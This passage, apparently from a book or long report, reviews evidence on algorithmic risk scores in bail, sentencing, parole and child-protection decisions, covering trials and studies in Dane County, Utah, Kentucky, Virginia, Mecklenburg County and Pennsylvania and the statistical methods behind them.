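The responder estimate also suggests that a better tool could reduce arrests. About three quarters of defendants already receive signature bonds, which release them without payment. If the same is true of responders, then nearly 4 in every 100 defendants are responders released this way. A tool that identified exactly those people could lower the arrest rate from 28 percent to about 24 percent while adding very few cash bails. No real tool could be so precise, and the PSA is not designed to identify responders, because it predicts who will get into trouble rather than whose behaviour bail would change.

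Before the final results were available, Dane County decided to have staff print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020 (Dane County Criminal Justice Council, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance*, 2019). The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reported that the PSA had not produced the hoped-for improvements, but still described it as a tool used in the county's release decisions.

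### Comparing the judge, the judge with the PSA and the PSA alone

Outcomes like the arrest rate do not show directly whether commissioners made better decisions. To judge that, researchers need to know how many people received cash bail unnecessarily, which they cannot observe because of the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* shows how randomising the advice partly overcomes this problem.

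Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 hearings. Because chance decided which hearings got the PSA, each half should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Call that number G. Commissioners give signature bonds to 560 of these people without the PSA and 580 with it, so the number who receive cash bail unnecessarily is G − 560 without the PSA and G − 580 with it. Nobody knows G, but it cancels out when the two are compared, so the PSA spares about 20 people from unnecessary bail. Missed risks are easier to count because the people involved were released and court records show what they did.

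The method assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the commissioner's decision. In Dane County, Hanson mentioned the PSA report on the record at hearings, so some defendants could have known about it. That would matter only if knowing about it changed how they behaved, which seems unlikely.

The researchers also used only each person's first arrest in the study period. People have a second hearing only if they are arrested again, and the PSA may have influenced whether that happened, so the people at second hearings may no longer be comparable. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) develops methods for including these later hearings.

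In the first year's cases, the PSA did not make judges' decisions significantly more or less accurate. Judges' decisions differed from the PSA's recommendation in about 30 percent of cases when they had not seen it and about 24 percent when they had. Their reasons for overriding it probably include what they heard at the hearing. The researchers found no clear improvement from these overrides.

No one in the trial was released or held by the PSA alone, but the researchers could still estimate how that would have turned out, because staff calculated the recommendation in every case. Among the 943 cases without a printout, the PSA recommended cash bail in 344 and the judge imposed it in only 238. They disagreed in both directions:

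| | PSA recommended a signature bond | PSA recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gave a signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 89 | 149 |

If the PSA's recommendations had always been followed, the 195 people in the top right would have received cash bail. The judge released them without payment, so the records show whether they were arrested again. Suppose 140 were not. Following the PSA would then have meant 140 unnecessary cash bails. It would also have spared the 89 people in the bottom left from cash bail, but how they would have behaved on a signature bond is unknown. Even if all 89 would have behaved well, following the PSA would still have led to 51 more unnecessary cash bails than the judge imposed.

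The researchers used a more precise version of this reasoning to put upper and lower limits on the difference. They found that the PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, especially among non-white defendants, with no clear reduction in missed risks. This is mainly because the PSA's recommendations were harsher. Most defendants are not arrested again, so requiring cash bail from more of them mostly adds people who would have behaved well anyway.

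Which system is better therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For violent arrests, the judge alone did better than the PSA alone if one unnecessary cash bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as one missed risk. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below these thresholds, the results were inconclusive. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100.

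These results depend on how Dane County turns scores into recommendations. A county that recommended cash bail only at higher scores would have fewer false positives from the same PSA. The researchers also gave each defendant's PSA inputs to Llama 3, an openly available language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It too was harsher than the judge and produced more false positives, so the problem was not limited to the PSA.

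They then looked for when a judge should see the PSA. The best rule they found was to provide it only when the scores for new arrests and missed court dates were both relatively high and the violence flag was on. That rule would have led to only about one fewer wrong decision per 100 cases than never providing the PSA.

### The Utah trial

The Access to Justice Lab ran similar trials elsewhere, including in four counties in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from Utah. Each defendant was randomly assigned either to a group whose PSA the judge would see or to a comparison group, and stayed in that group for every arrest. This prevented a judge who had seen someone's score from later meeting the same person in the comparison group.

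Utah judges made the first release decision without a hearing, so no lawyer argued the case and the defendant was not there. They read the charges, a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and any criminal records they chose to look up online. Defendants could not tell whether the judge had seen the PSA, so it could hardly have affected them except through the judge's decision. The study left out an unknown number of people with records from other states, because the software could not read those records.

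The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in Dane County but much more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah. In Utah, the PSA recommended release without cash bail for about two thirds of defendants, while judges released only 18 percent on those terms without the PSA and 24 percent with it. In 46 percent of all cases, judges saw a recommendation to release but still imposed cash bail or made a stricter decision.

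The paper gives rearrest rates for each combination of decision and recommendation. Weighting them by the number of cases gives an overall rate of about 16 percent without the PSA and 17 percent with it, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. So with the PSA, judges in Utah required cash bail from about 5 fewer people in every 100, with no clear increase in rearrests, though a rise of up to about 2 points is still possible. How much the PSA reduced time in jail is also unclear, because a person who owes no cash bail may still be held on another charge or for immigration proceedings.

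The Utah figures are also some evidence against the idea that the PSA sorts people poorly. In the group without the PSA, about 13 percent of the people it would have recommended for release were arrested again, compared with about 22 percent of the rest. The difference is fairly clear, although the recommendation reflects local policy as well as the scores.

Defendants who had to post cash bail were arrested more often than those released without it, even when the PSA made the same recommendation for both. Among people the PSA recommended for release but whose judges did not see the PSA, the rates were 14 percent with bail and about 10 percent without. Judges may have imposed bail on people who looked more dangerous in the police officer's account, so the difference does not show that bail causes crime.

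### Triage scores

The Dane County researchers suspected that bail changed the behaviour of very few people. Imai and colleagues argue that the basic design of risk scores ignores this problem. A risk score predicts what a person will do if released, but a judge also needs to know what the person will do otherwise. They propose "triage scores", which estimate both. For a choice between release and cash bail, there are four kinds of defendant:

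| Group | If released without payment | If given cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |

Bail helps only the preventable group, the responders discussed earlier. It makes things worse for the backlash group, perhaps because people who can't pay lose their jobs while in jail. The team's earlier Dane County analysis left this group out by assuming that bail never makes anyone's behaviour worse. An ordinary risk score is high for both preventable and hopeless defendants, since both would be arrested again if released.

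Suppose that two defendants each have a 30 percent chance of a new arrest if released. Cash bail would lower the chance to 10 percent for one of them and to 29 percent for the other. They have the same risk score, but bail prevents 20 times as much crime in one case as in the other. In the simplest version of the framework, a judge should impose bail only if

R₀ − R₁ > c

where R₀ is the chance of a new arrest if the person is released, R₁ is the chance with cash bail, and c is the cost of imposing bail as a fraction of the cost of a new arrest. If c is 0.1, bail makes sense for the first defendant, whose risk falls by 0.2, but not for the second, whose risk falls by 0.01. Using an ordinary risk score amounts to leaving out R₁ and imposing bail whenever R₀ is greater than c. Both defendants would then get bail, as though an arrest after bail cost nothing.

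The same rule applies to the Dane County estimate. If bail prevents an arrest for only about 5 percent of defendants and never causes one, imposing it on a typical defendant is worthwhile only if it does less than one twentieth as much harm as an arrest. For a person who goes to jail because they can't pay, the harm could easily be greater.

Each person gets only one decision, so nobody can see which of the four groups a person belongs to. The rule above needs only R₀ and R₁, though, and researchers can estimate each from similar defendants who received different decisions. This works only if they know everything that influenced the judge's choice. Utah suits this method because the researchers obtained the files that the judges read and used a language model to turn the police officers' accounts into data for the analysis. The estimates could still be wrong if a judge acted on something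 outside the file, such as a memory of the defendant from an earlier case.

Imai and colleagues also allow for what they call regret, an extra penalty for a decision when a different one would have turned out well. Imposing cash bail on a safe defendant then counts as worse than imposing it on a preventable one, even though neither is arrested afterwards. This reflects a common view that it is worse to burden a person when there was nothing to prevent, though some people may object that the defendant pays the same bail either way.

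The researchers then compared Utah judges' decisions with and without the PSA under many different assumptions about these costs. The more harmful they assumed cash bail to be, the wider the range of other assumptions under which the PSA improved decisions, mostly because judges who saw it demanded cash less often. When they assumed bail did little harm, the PSA's advantage shrank or reversed, and under some assumptions they could not tell from the data whether decisions were better with or without it. Someone who thinks unnecessary bail is a serious harm and someone who cares mainly about preventing crime could therefore disagree about whether the PSA helped in the same trial.

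Triage scores are still only a proposal, and Imai and colleagues did not build one for a court to use. A court that wanted one would first have to decide how much unnecessary bail it would accept to prevent one arrest. It would also need good estimates of how bail changes behaviour, which are much harder to get than estimates of risk. The Access to Justice Lab plans to check whether poor sorting and a lack of responders also explain the results of its PSA trials outside Dane County.

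## Statewide adoption in Kentucky and Virginia

The Dane County trial measured the effect of one more printout in a court where judges already knew the PSA. When a state makes risk scores compulsory, every judge gets them, and the law may also recommend how to act on them. Nobody randomised the laws in Kentucky and Virginia, so researchers had to estimate what would have happened without them. But the researchers had far more cases than any trial and could follow the courts for years.

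### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky had used some kind of pretrial score inconsistently since the 1970s. By 2010, after a decade of growth, its jails and prisons were a heavy burden on the state budget. A law passed in February 2011 and effective that June made the score a mandatory part of every bail decision. It also made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, although judges could depart from it, as Stevenson and Doleac explain.

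Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) uses records of more than a million Kentucky criminal cases to compare outcomes before and after the law.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Release without money bail | 21% | 34% |
| Release within three days | 63% | 67% |
| Missed court dates | 7.6% | 9.6% |

Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people in jail changed much less. Before the law, 63 of every 100 defendants got out within three days, and judges had released only 21 without money bail. So at least 42 got out after a judge set money bail, presumably by paying it.

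Many of the people the law spared from money bail were probably like those 42. For every 100 defendants, 13 more avoided money bail, but only 4 more got out within three days. If nothing else changed, about 9 of the 13 would have paid bail and gone home anyway. They still benefited, because they kept their money or did not have to borrow any, but the legislature aimed to hold fewer people.

Another possible reason is that judges became stricter with some of the defendants who still had to pay, so extra detentions in that group cancelled out extra releases in another.

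Release increased far less than the law's default implied. Stevenson and Doleac's 2018 brief gives the 63 and 67 percent release rates for low- and moderate-risk defendants only, an increase of four percentage points. They calculate that the increase would have been 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

### Could something else explain the Kentucky results?

With this many cases, chance is a minor concern. For two groups of 500,000, the formula used for the Dane County trial gives a minimum detectable effect on release of about 0.3 percentage points. The greater concern is that something besides the risk score may have changed in 2011.

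The law made the score mandatory and made release the default at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Judges may have learned something from the scores, or they may have found it easier to release people once release became the default. The economist Alex Albright, who studied the effect of the law's lenient recommendations, argues that algorithms can change decisions by shifting incentives as well as by providing information.

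The law also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. If the people who got citations were mostly those likely to appear in court, the defendants still arrested would have been more likely to miss court as a group, even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

The rise in missed court dates is larger than the extra releases can easily explain. Even if the four newly released people in every 100 missed court at three times the old rate, they would have added less than one percentage point to a rate that rose by two. The rest might have come from the nine in every 100 who would have been released anyway but no longer had money at stake. To explain all of it, about one in eight of them would have had to miss court because they had not paid bail. In Dane County, researchers estimated that only about 5 percent of defendants were responders. So either money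 bail affected more people in Kentucky, or part of the rise had another cause.

### The effect faded

"Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of the rise in release without money bail had disappeared. The overall release rate fell back sooner, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law. Researchers with data only through the end of 2011 would have reported a much more successful reform.

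Kentucky replaced its own instrument with the PSA in 2013, partway through this period. An early report found fewer arrests after the switch, but the new tool did not restore the earlier change in bail-setting. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's later report, *Disparate Justice*, found that nearly 60 percent of the state's cases were still subject to money bail.

Judges may have drifted back because releasing people is riskier for them than jailing people. Kentucky's circuit judges are elected, and Stevenson and Doleac note the common belief that voters punish a judge whose released defendant commits a crime but may not notice when a judge jails someone harmless. Judges may also have noticed the rise in missed court dates, or returned to habit. We can't tell from statewide release rates which of these mattered most.

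In the earlier formula for net gain, fading lowers c, the share of cases in which the score changes the decision. The state still pays staff to score every defendant, so a reform that was worth its cost in the first year may not be in the fifth.

### Race and region in Kentucky

Kentucky judges differed greatly in how often they followed the default of releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Some did so for more than 70 percent of these defendants, the median judge for 37 percent, and others almost never.

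Differences like these can widen racial gaps across a state even if each judge treats black and white defendants alike. Suppose two regions each release 20 percent of defendants without money bail, regardless of race. After a reform, judges raise the rate for both races to 45 percent in the first region and 25 percent in the second. If 80 percent of white defendants live in the first region and 80 percent of black defendants live in the second, the statewide rate rises from 20 percent for both groups to 41 percent for white defendants and 29 percent for black defendants.

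Similarly, racial gaps grew in Kentucky after the state made risk scores mandatory. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, attribute this largely to regional differences in how much judges adopted the reform. Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others.

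These findings don't show that the formula scored black defendants too harshly or that individual judges became more biased. But a black defendant who had to pay bail because of where he lived was as badly off as if either had been true. To prevent this, a state would have to check which courts were following the recommendations, as well as whether the scores were biased.

### Virginia's sentencing score

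Virginia uses its risk score after conviction. In 1994, the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. According to *Assessing Risk*, it adopted risk assessment to avert a fiscal "collapse" of its prison system by sending fewer nonviolent offenders to prison. The legislature wanted to divert 25 percent of these offenders from jail or prison.

The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission built the tool from the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders, tried a version in six judicial circuits, and introduced a revised one statewide in July 2002. The tool adds up points for facts such as criminal record, gender, employment and marital status to predict whether a person will be convicted of a new felony within three years of returning to the community. Being under 30 adds 13 points, more than the nine added for having been locked up five or more times as an adult.

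Offenders are eligible for the assessment only if they have a conviction for a drug offence, larceny or fraud, have no violent conviction, and the state's sentencing guidelines already recommend jail or prison. If the score is below a cutoff, staff tick a box on the cover sheet that recommends an alternative punishment. For a person facing up to a year in jail, the alternative is probation or another sentence outside custody, and for a person facing prison, it can also be a shorter term in jail.

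The judge can ignore the recommendation. Most felony convictions come from guilty pleas, and the score is available while the lawyers negotiate, so the prosecutor may be partly responsible for what appears to be the judge's decision. Stevenson and Doleac found that offenders recommended for diversion received it in 44 percent of cases. *Judging Risk*, a separate study of Virginia sentencing, found that judges varied greatly in how they used the tool and were divided in their attitudes to it.

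An earlier evaluation, *Using risk assessment to inform sentencing decisions for nonviolent offenders in Virginia*, examined how well the instrument worked. But as Stevenson points out, it did not compare decisions made with the instrument to decisions made without it.

### Offenders just above and below the cutoff

Stevenson and Doleac first tested whether the recommendation affected sentences. Two offenders whose scores differ by about a point should be similar, but if the cutoff falls between them, only one is recommended for diversion. A sudden jump in sentences at the cutoff is therefore probably due to the recommendation. Researchers call this method a regression discontinuity.

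The method fails if staff adjust scores to put particular people on the lenient side of the cutoff. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of this. Scores did not cluster near the cutoff, and offenders on either side of it were similar in age, race, gender, criminal record and recommended sentence.

In the 2019 working paper, offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The appendix to the published version (Stevenson and Doleac 2023) gives nearly the same result. Sentences differed by 1.75 months at the cutoff, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months. The margin of error is about 1.6 months, so the true difference could be quite small.

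The jump is good evidence that the recommendation affected sentences for people near the cutoff, but it does not show that the tool made sentencing more lenient. Judges may have become more lenient with offenders who had the box ticked, harsher with those who did not, or both. Any of these would produce the same jump.

### Eligible and ineligible offenders

To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for the score with offenders who were not, before and after July 2002. The estimate is

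effect = (E₂ − E₁) − (I₂ − I₁)

where E₁ and E₂ are the average outcomes for eligible offenders before and after adoption, and I₁ and I₂ are the averages for ineligible offenders. Suppose that incarceration rose by 3 points among eligible offenders and 2 points among ineligible ones. The estimated effect is then 1 point. The other 2 points count as something that would have happened anyway. This method is called difference-in-differences.

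The table gives the results from the 2023 appendix, based on 64,675 cases over four years. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +1.0 point | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Sentence length | +4% | 0 to +9% |
| New felony conviction within three years | +0.8 points | −0.3 to +1.9 |

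The tool was supposed to reduce incarceration but evidently did not. The 2019 paper suggests why. After adoption, sentences became about 7 percent shorter for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted risk and about 10 percent longer for the fifth with the highest. The tool could only recommend leniency, but judges and prosecutors seem to have treated the absence of a recommendation as a reason to be strict.

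There is no robust evidence that shifting custody from low-risk to high-risk offenders reduced crime. The estimates make a fall of more than about three convictions per 1,000 offenders unlikely, and a small rise is possible. The working paper reports a statistically significant increase of about one point, and the appendix reports a significant increase of 1.6 points when the three years start at release instead of at sentencing. But the researchers found no clear change in new charges. The published paper by Stevenson and Doleac (2024) concludes only that there were no detectable gains in public safety or reductions in incarceration.

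A rough calculation shows how little crime the shift could have prevented. Suppose that the average sentence is ten months, and that over three years 24 percent of the highest-risk fifth and 12 percent of the lowest-risk fifth would get a new felony conviction if free. An extra month in custody for the first group prevents about 0.67 convictions per 100 people. Releasing the second group three weeks earlier adds about 0.23 per 100. Since each group is a fifth of offenders, the net reduction is

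0.2 × (0.67 − 0.23) ≈ 0.09 points

or about one conviction for every 1,100 offenders. The study could probably have detected an effect of 1.5 points or more. So it can't rule out that the reshuffling prevented a few crimes, but it can rule out a benefit large enough to interest most legislators.

The score's modest accuracy also limited the gains. Its AUC was 0.579, barely better than guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model with many more facts, including race, and it reached only 0.591. They think accuracy was low mainly because eligible offenders are so alike. Virginia's tool has to rank people with similar, fairly minor offences, which is harder than telling a 19-year-old with a drug conviction from a 70-year-old leaving prison after 40 years.

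The working paper found no evidence that prison made high-risk offenders more likely to commit crimes later, which would have cancelled out the benefit of holding them. It tested this using the jump in incarceration at the cutoff. Incarceration reduced reoffending on balance for up to seven years after sentencing.

### How reliable is the Virginia comparison?

The method assumes that, without the tool, outcomes for eligible and ineligible offenders would have moved in parallel. Virginia is a good place to make this assumption because the Sentencing Commission keeps detailed records of every change to sentencing policy. The only other change that coincided with adoption gave prosecutors and probation officers easier access to juvenile records, and it applied to all cases.

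The share of eligible offenders who were under 23 also fell by 1.6 percentage points after adoption, which could have distorted a simple before-and-after comparison like the one in Kentucky. But the share fell by about the same amount among ineligible offenders, so the change cancels out when the two groups are compared.

The estimated rise in new convictions still depends somewhat on the comparison group. It was 1.3 points when Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible offenders only with ineligible people convicted of the same types of offence, and 0.1 points when they left those ineligible people out and compared eligible offenders with everyone else.

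Only about 70 percent of apparently eligible offenders received a score, partly because the researchers' definition of eligibility was slightly too broad and partly because staff skipped some assessments, especially when lawyers had already agreed on a sentence. The estimates therefore measure the effect of the policy as courts carried it out, and would understate the effect of scoring everyone. The working paper also reports signs that judges used the scores less over time, as in Kentucky.

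A separate Virginia tool, used for people convicted of rape or sexual assault, raised the guidelines' maximum recommended sentence for high scorers and left it unchanged for low scorers. Yet after adoption, people convicted of rape were about 5 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were roughly 24 percent shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect, as several judges had suggested to them, that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient. The result comes from the working paper and is based on a small group, but it is another case in which judges responded to the absence of a recommendation.

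### Leniency towards young defendants

Judges and prosecutors departed from the score most systematically when the defendant was young. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young people get high scores. Among offenders with the same recommended sentence, those aged 23 or over were 15 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk than those under 23. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because immature and impulsive people seem less to blame.

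According to the 2023 appendix, this leniency meant that offenders under 23 got sentences about 23 percent shorter than older offenders with the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge. The Equal Justice Initiative reported Stevenson as saying that people get a stigmatising label "largely because they're 19 years old".

This is another example of the omitted payoff problem, since a judge may give a 19-year-old probation knowing that he is likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies, including the New York simulation, may have mistaken such choices for prediction errors and so overestimated what an algorithm could achieve. Their argument applies less to Rambachan's later test, because one version allowed for judges treating age groups differently and still found mistakes.

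The tool reduced some of the leniency toward young offenders. After adoption, offenders under 23 became about 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated and received sentences about 12 percent longer, both relative to older offenders.

### If judges had always followed the score

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if courts had followed every recommendation. The results depend on whether diverting a person facing prison means probation or a shorter jail term, and on how courts would treat everyone above the cutoff. The appendix gives four versions of the simulation. The last column shows how much the chance of incarceration would rise for people under 23 relative to older people.

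| Simulated policy | Jail or prison | Sentence length | Under-23s relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low-risk offenders avoid custody | −19 points | −40% | +12 points |
| Low-risk offenders avoid jail, but those facing prison get a year in jail | −7 points | −12% | +8 points |
| Same as the second policy, with average sentences for everyone above the cutoff | +5 points | −20% | +11 points |
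| Same as the first policy, with average sentences for everyone above the cutoff | −7 points | −51% | +16 points |

The average in the last two rows is the average sentence judges gave to people with the same score and recommended sentence. Using this average probably explains why more people go to jail in the third row even though sentences get shorter overall. If 80 of 100 people get ten months and 20 get probation, the average is eight months, and the simulation assigns all 100 people eight months in jail.

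Full compliance could thus have produced much of the reduction in incarceration that Virginia wanted, but it would have put young people at a disadvantage. In the first two versions, the age gap widens because more older offenders go free. In the last two, young offenders also lose the leniency judges had shown them. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much weight a court should give to immaturity, which a risk score can't determine.

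The simulations change only the sentences and hold everything else fixed. Prosecutors might have responded to automatic diversion by offering tougher plea deals or choosing charges that made a defendant ineligible. Courts would also have needed somewhere to send the people they diverted. *Risk and Resources*, based on 24 interviews about low-level sentencing in Virginia, identifies the availability of local alternative programmes as one influence on how judges use the score. A judge may agree that a defendant is low risk but have no treatment programme nearby. A lack of programmes can't fully explain the low rates of diversion, since Stevenson and Doleac found them even in many of the most populous counties.

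Full compliance would have had a less predictable effect on the racial gap in incarceration. White offenders were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk than black offenders with the same recommended sentence, mainly because of differences in past incarceration, employment, gender and marital status. Even so, the results of the four simulations ranged from the gap narrowing by 2 points to it widening by 3.

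The tool had no clear effect on racial gaps across the state, although the working paper's estimates did not exclude a relative increase of up to 12 percent in black offenders' sentences. In the courts where the score seemed to influence judges most, black offenders became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up than comparable white offenders, and their sentences became 17 percent longer, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's account of the study. This was partly because black offenders had higher scores. Judges in those courts were also more willing to overlook a high score when the offender was white.

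## Studies that report benefits, and what pooled reviews conclude

Several studies are more favourable to risk scores than the Dane County trial and the statewide studies of Kentucky and Virginia. In one North Carolina county, fewer people went to jail after a reform that included the PSA. In Pennsylvania, forecasts seem to have reduced rearrests among people on parole. In a randomised trial in child protection, giving social workers a score reduced injuries to children.

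### Less money bail in Mecklenburg County

Mecklenburg County, which includes Charlotte, adopted the PSA in June 2014. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) used 93,950 cases to estimate what followed. The research organisation MDRC carried out the study with funding from Arnold Ventures, which created the PSA.

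The researchers used an interrupted time series. They fitted a trend to cases that began between January 2012 and May 2014, then extended it to predict what would have happened without the switch. The table compares the prediction with the actual results for people arrested in December 2014, six months after the switch.

| Outcome | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Money bail | 51.1% | 40.4% |
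| Booked into jail | 72.8% | 62.9% |
| Found guilty within 18 months | 33.2% | 29.4% |
| Missed a court date | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| New criminal charge before the case ended | 25.3% | 27.7% |

About 10 more people in every 100 avoided jail at the start of their case. Fewer were convicted, perhaps because people who are already free have less reason to plead guilty. But most of those who avoided jail would have spent only a day or two there. The share of people held for more than ten days hardly changed.

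Redcross and colleagues conclude that the county achieved this without sacrificing public safety, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. The study found no clear rise in crime, but it can't rule out a modest one. New charges were 2.4 points above the prediction, and the monthly figures varied so much that the researchers did not report whether any difference was statistically significant.

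Part of the increase may have come from a change in who was arrested. Police made fewer arrests for misdemeanours, so the share of cases involving a felony rose from 29.5 to 31.7 percent. Even if people charged with felonies were 20 percentage points more likely to face a new charge, this shift would add less than half a point to the overall rate. More defendants also had several recent arrests, which could account for some of the remaining increase.

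### Separating the score from the reform

The county changed much more than its risk score. It trained court staff, revised its procedures and encouraged them to release most people without money bail. Suppose that a court with neither a score nor new bail rules releases 50 percent of defendants, and that after adopting both it releases 60 percent:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
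| Old bail rules | 50% | ? |
| New bail rules | ? | 60% |

The new rules alone might have produced the whole increase, the score alone might have, or the increase might have required both. Researchers need at least one of the missing figures to find out which.

Mecklenburg's procedures provide some evidence on the lower left cell. A magistrate sees each person soon after arrest, before staff have prepared the PSA report, and only people who remain in custody go before a judge who has it. Most of the change happened at the magistrates' hearings, before the score was available. Of the people arrested in December 2014, 57.3 percent stayed in custody after those hearings, compared with a predicted 72.8 percent.

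Domestic violence cases give a rough test of the score itself, because state law generally sends them straight to a judge. Judges set money bail in 51.2 percent of those cases, close to the predicted 54 percent. But they already had another risk score, Virginia's pretrial instrument, which the county had used since 2011. Redcross and colleagues note in a supplementary report that the study therefore can't show what happens when a court adopts its first risk score.

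The researchers suggest that officials might be unwilling to release many more people without a risk tool. That is plausible, and it would make the PSA useful even if nobody learned much from it. But the benefit would then come from political cover, which a clear rule in favour of release might also provide.

New Jersey's 2017 reform combined even more changes. The state adopted the PSA, almost stopped using money bail and set deadlines for trials. MDRC's *Effects of New Jersey's Criminal Justice Reform* lists among its methods a comparative interrupted time series, which also follows places that did not reform. This helps to rule out other explanations, such as a national fall in arrests. It can't separate the PSA's effect from those of the other changes, because they all reached the same courts at about the same time.

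### Parole forecasts in Pennsylvania

In 2008, after people on parole shot and killed two police officers, Pennsylvania's governor ordered a review of the parole system. The state later commissioned forecasts made with a random forest, a machine-learning model that combines the votes of many decision trees. For each prisoner, the model predicted either an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for another crime, or no arrest. It also rated how consistently the trees supported the prediction.

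*An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) compared prisoners whose forecasts were ready before their hearings in the second half of 2012 with those whose forecasts arrived too late because of delays in introducing the system. The timing seemed to have little to do with the prisoner, so the two groups were almost like those in a randomised trial.

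The one large exception was that staff gave priority to people convicted of violent crimes, who made up 54 percent of the group with forecasts and 34 percent of the group without. The parole board released 58 percent of first-time applicants when it had forecasts and 62 percent when it did not. The imbalance could explain about half of that 4-point gap. People convicted of violent crimes were about 10 percentage points less likely to get parole, so making up 20 points more of the group would lower its release rate by about 2 points.

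Berk therefore analysed the two kinds of prisoner separately. The table shows the share of people without a violent conviction who got parole, counting only highly reliable forecasts.

| Forecast | Board did not have it | Board had it |
|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 70% | 73% |
| Arrest for a nonviolent crime | 51% | 52% |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 54% | 39% |

This is consistent with the board using the forecasts sensibly. The pattern for people convicted of violent crimes is harder to explain. Their release rate barely changed, from 40 to 41 percent, when the model predicted violence with high reliability, but it fell from 61 to 43 percent when the reliability was moderate.

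Berk concludes that, on balance, the forecasts reduced rearrests for both violent and nonviolent crimes. This is among the best evidence in favour of risk scores in criminal justice, since the parole board did not achieve the reduction simply by keeping many more people in prison. Forecasts may also have a larger effect on outcomes in parole than in bail, because a person refused parole stays in prison, while many Dane County defendants who lost a signature bond got a low cash bail instead.

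The rearrest result comes from a form of regression discontinuity, so it depends on more assumptions than the comparison of parole decisions. The findings also warrant caution because the study covers a trial period when staff were still learning to use the forecasts, and because Berk had helped develop them.

The gain was probably much smaller than the forecasts' accuracy suggests. Of the people released after a first hearing, 58 percent were arrested again within two years. Berk projected that the figure would be about 27 percent if the board released only people who were predicted to avoid arrest. But the board did not adopt that policy, which would have kept many more people in prison.

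### A trial in child protection

The clearest randomised evidence of a benefit comes from child protection rather than the courts. Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of possible abuse or neglect each year and can't visit every family. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested whether a score helped one county choose which families to investigate.

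In that county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to review new reports. One member looks up the family's history, and the team has only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. It sends one in about 30 percent of cases. For a random selection of families, the team could also consult a score from 1 to 20, which predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The score was based on past child welfare records that the team could already read. Using the score was voluntary, and teams used it in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

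In the trial, which had a sample of 4,681, hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower when teams had access to the score, although the teams investigated about the same share of families. A broader index of harm, also based on hospital records, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small average change. The improvement was concentrated among the children at risk of the most serious harm.

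The teams investigated more of the children who would otherwise have come to harm but, surprisingly, not more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, leaving them more time to consider what had recently changed. Notes from the meetings support this, and the gains were largest in complicated cases. Workers may also have looked for children whom a visit would help rather than those at the highest overall risk, which is the same distinction that underlies the triage scores proposed for courts.

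Several differences from bail could explain why this score did more good. An investigator can offer a family services or, in extreme cases, remove a child from danger, whereas bail changes the behaviour of few defendants, so r in the earlier formula for net gain may be larger. The social workers also discussed each case as a group, and larger teams made fairer decisions with the score. Finally, they were trying to prevent roughly the same harm that the researchers measured, while a judge has to balance public safety against the defendant's liberty.

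The outcome measure is also unusually good, because hospitals record injuries whether or not the agency investigates, so the result does not depend on the agency's own records. The researchers registered the trial in advance, which left them less room to choose a favourable outcome afterwards. But the trial covered only one county. The benefit did not come from following the score, and the explanation for it remains tentative. The pandemic disrupted a similar trial elsewhere too much for it to show whether children were better off.

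The trial's findings on race are encouraging but uncertain. Teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk Black children, with no clear increase in harm, but Black children made up only 4 percent of the sample. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. According to Grimon and Mills, an earlier version of that study found smaller racial disparities after the county adopted the tool, but less clear effects on children's welfare. Vaithianathan led the development of both tools.

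### What happens when the studies are pooled

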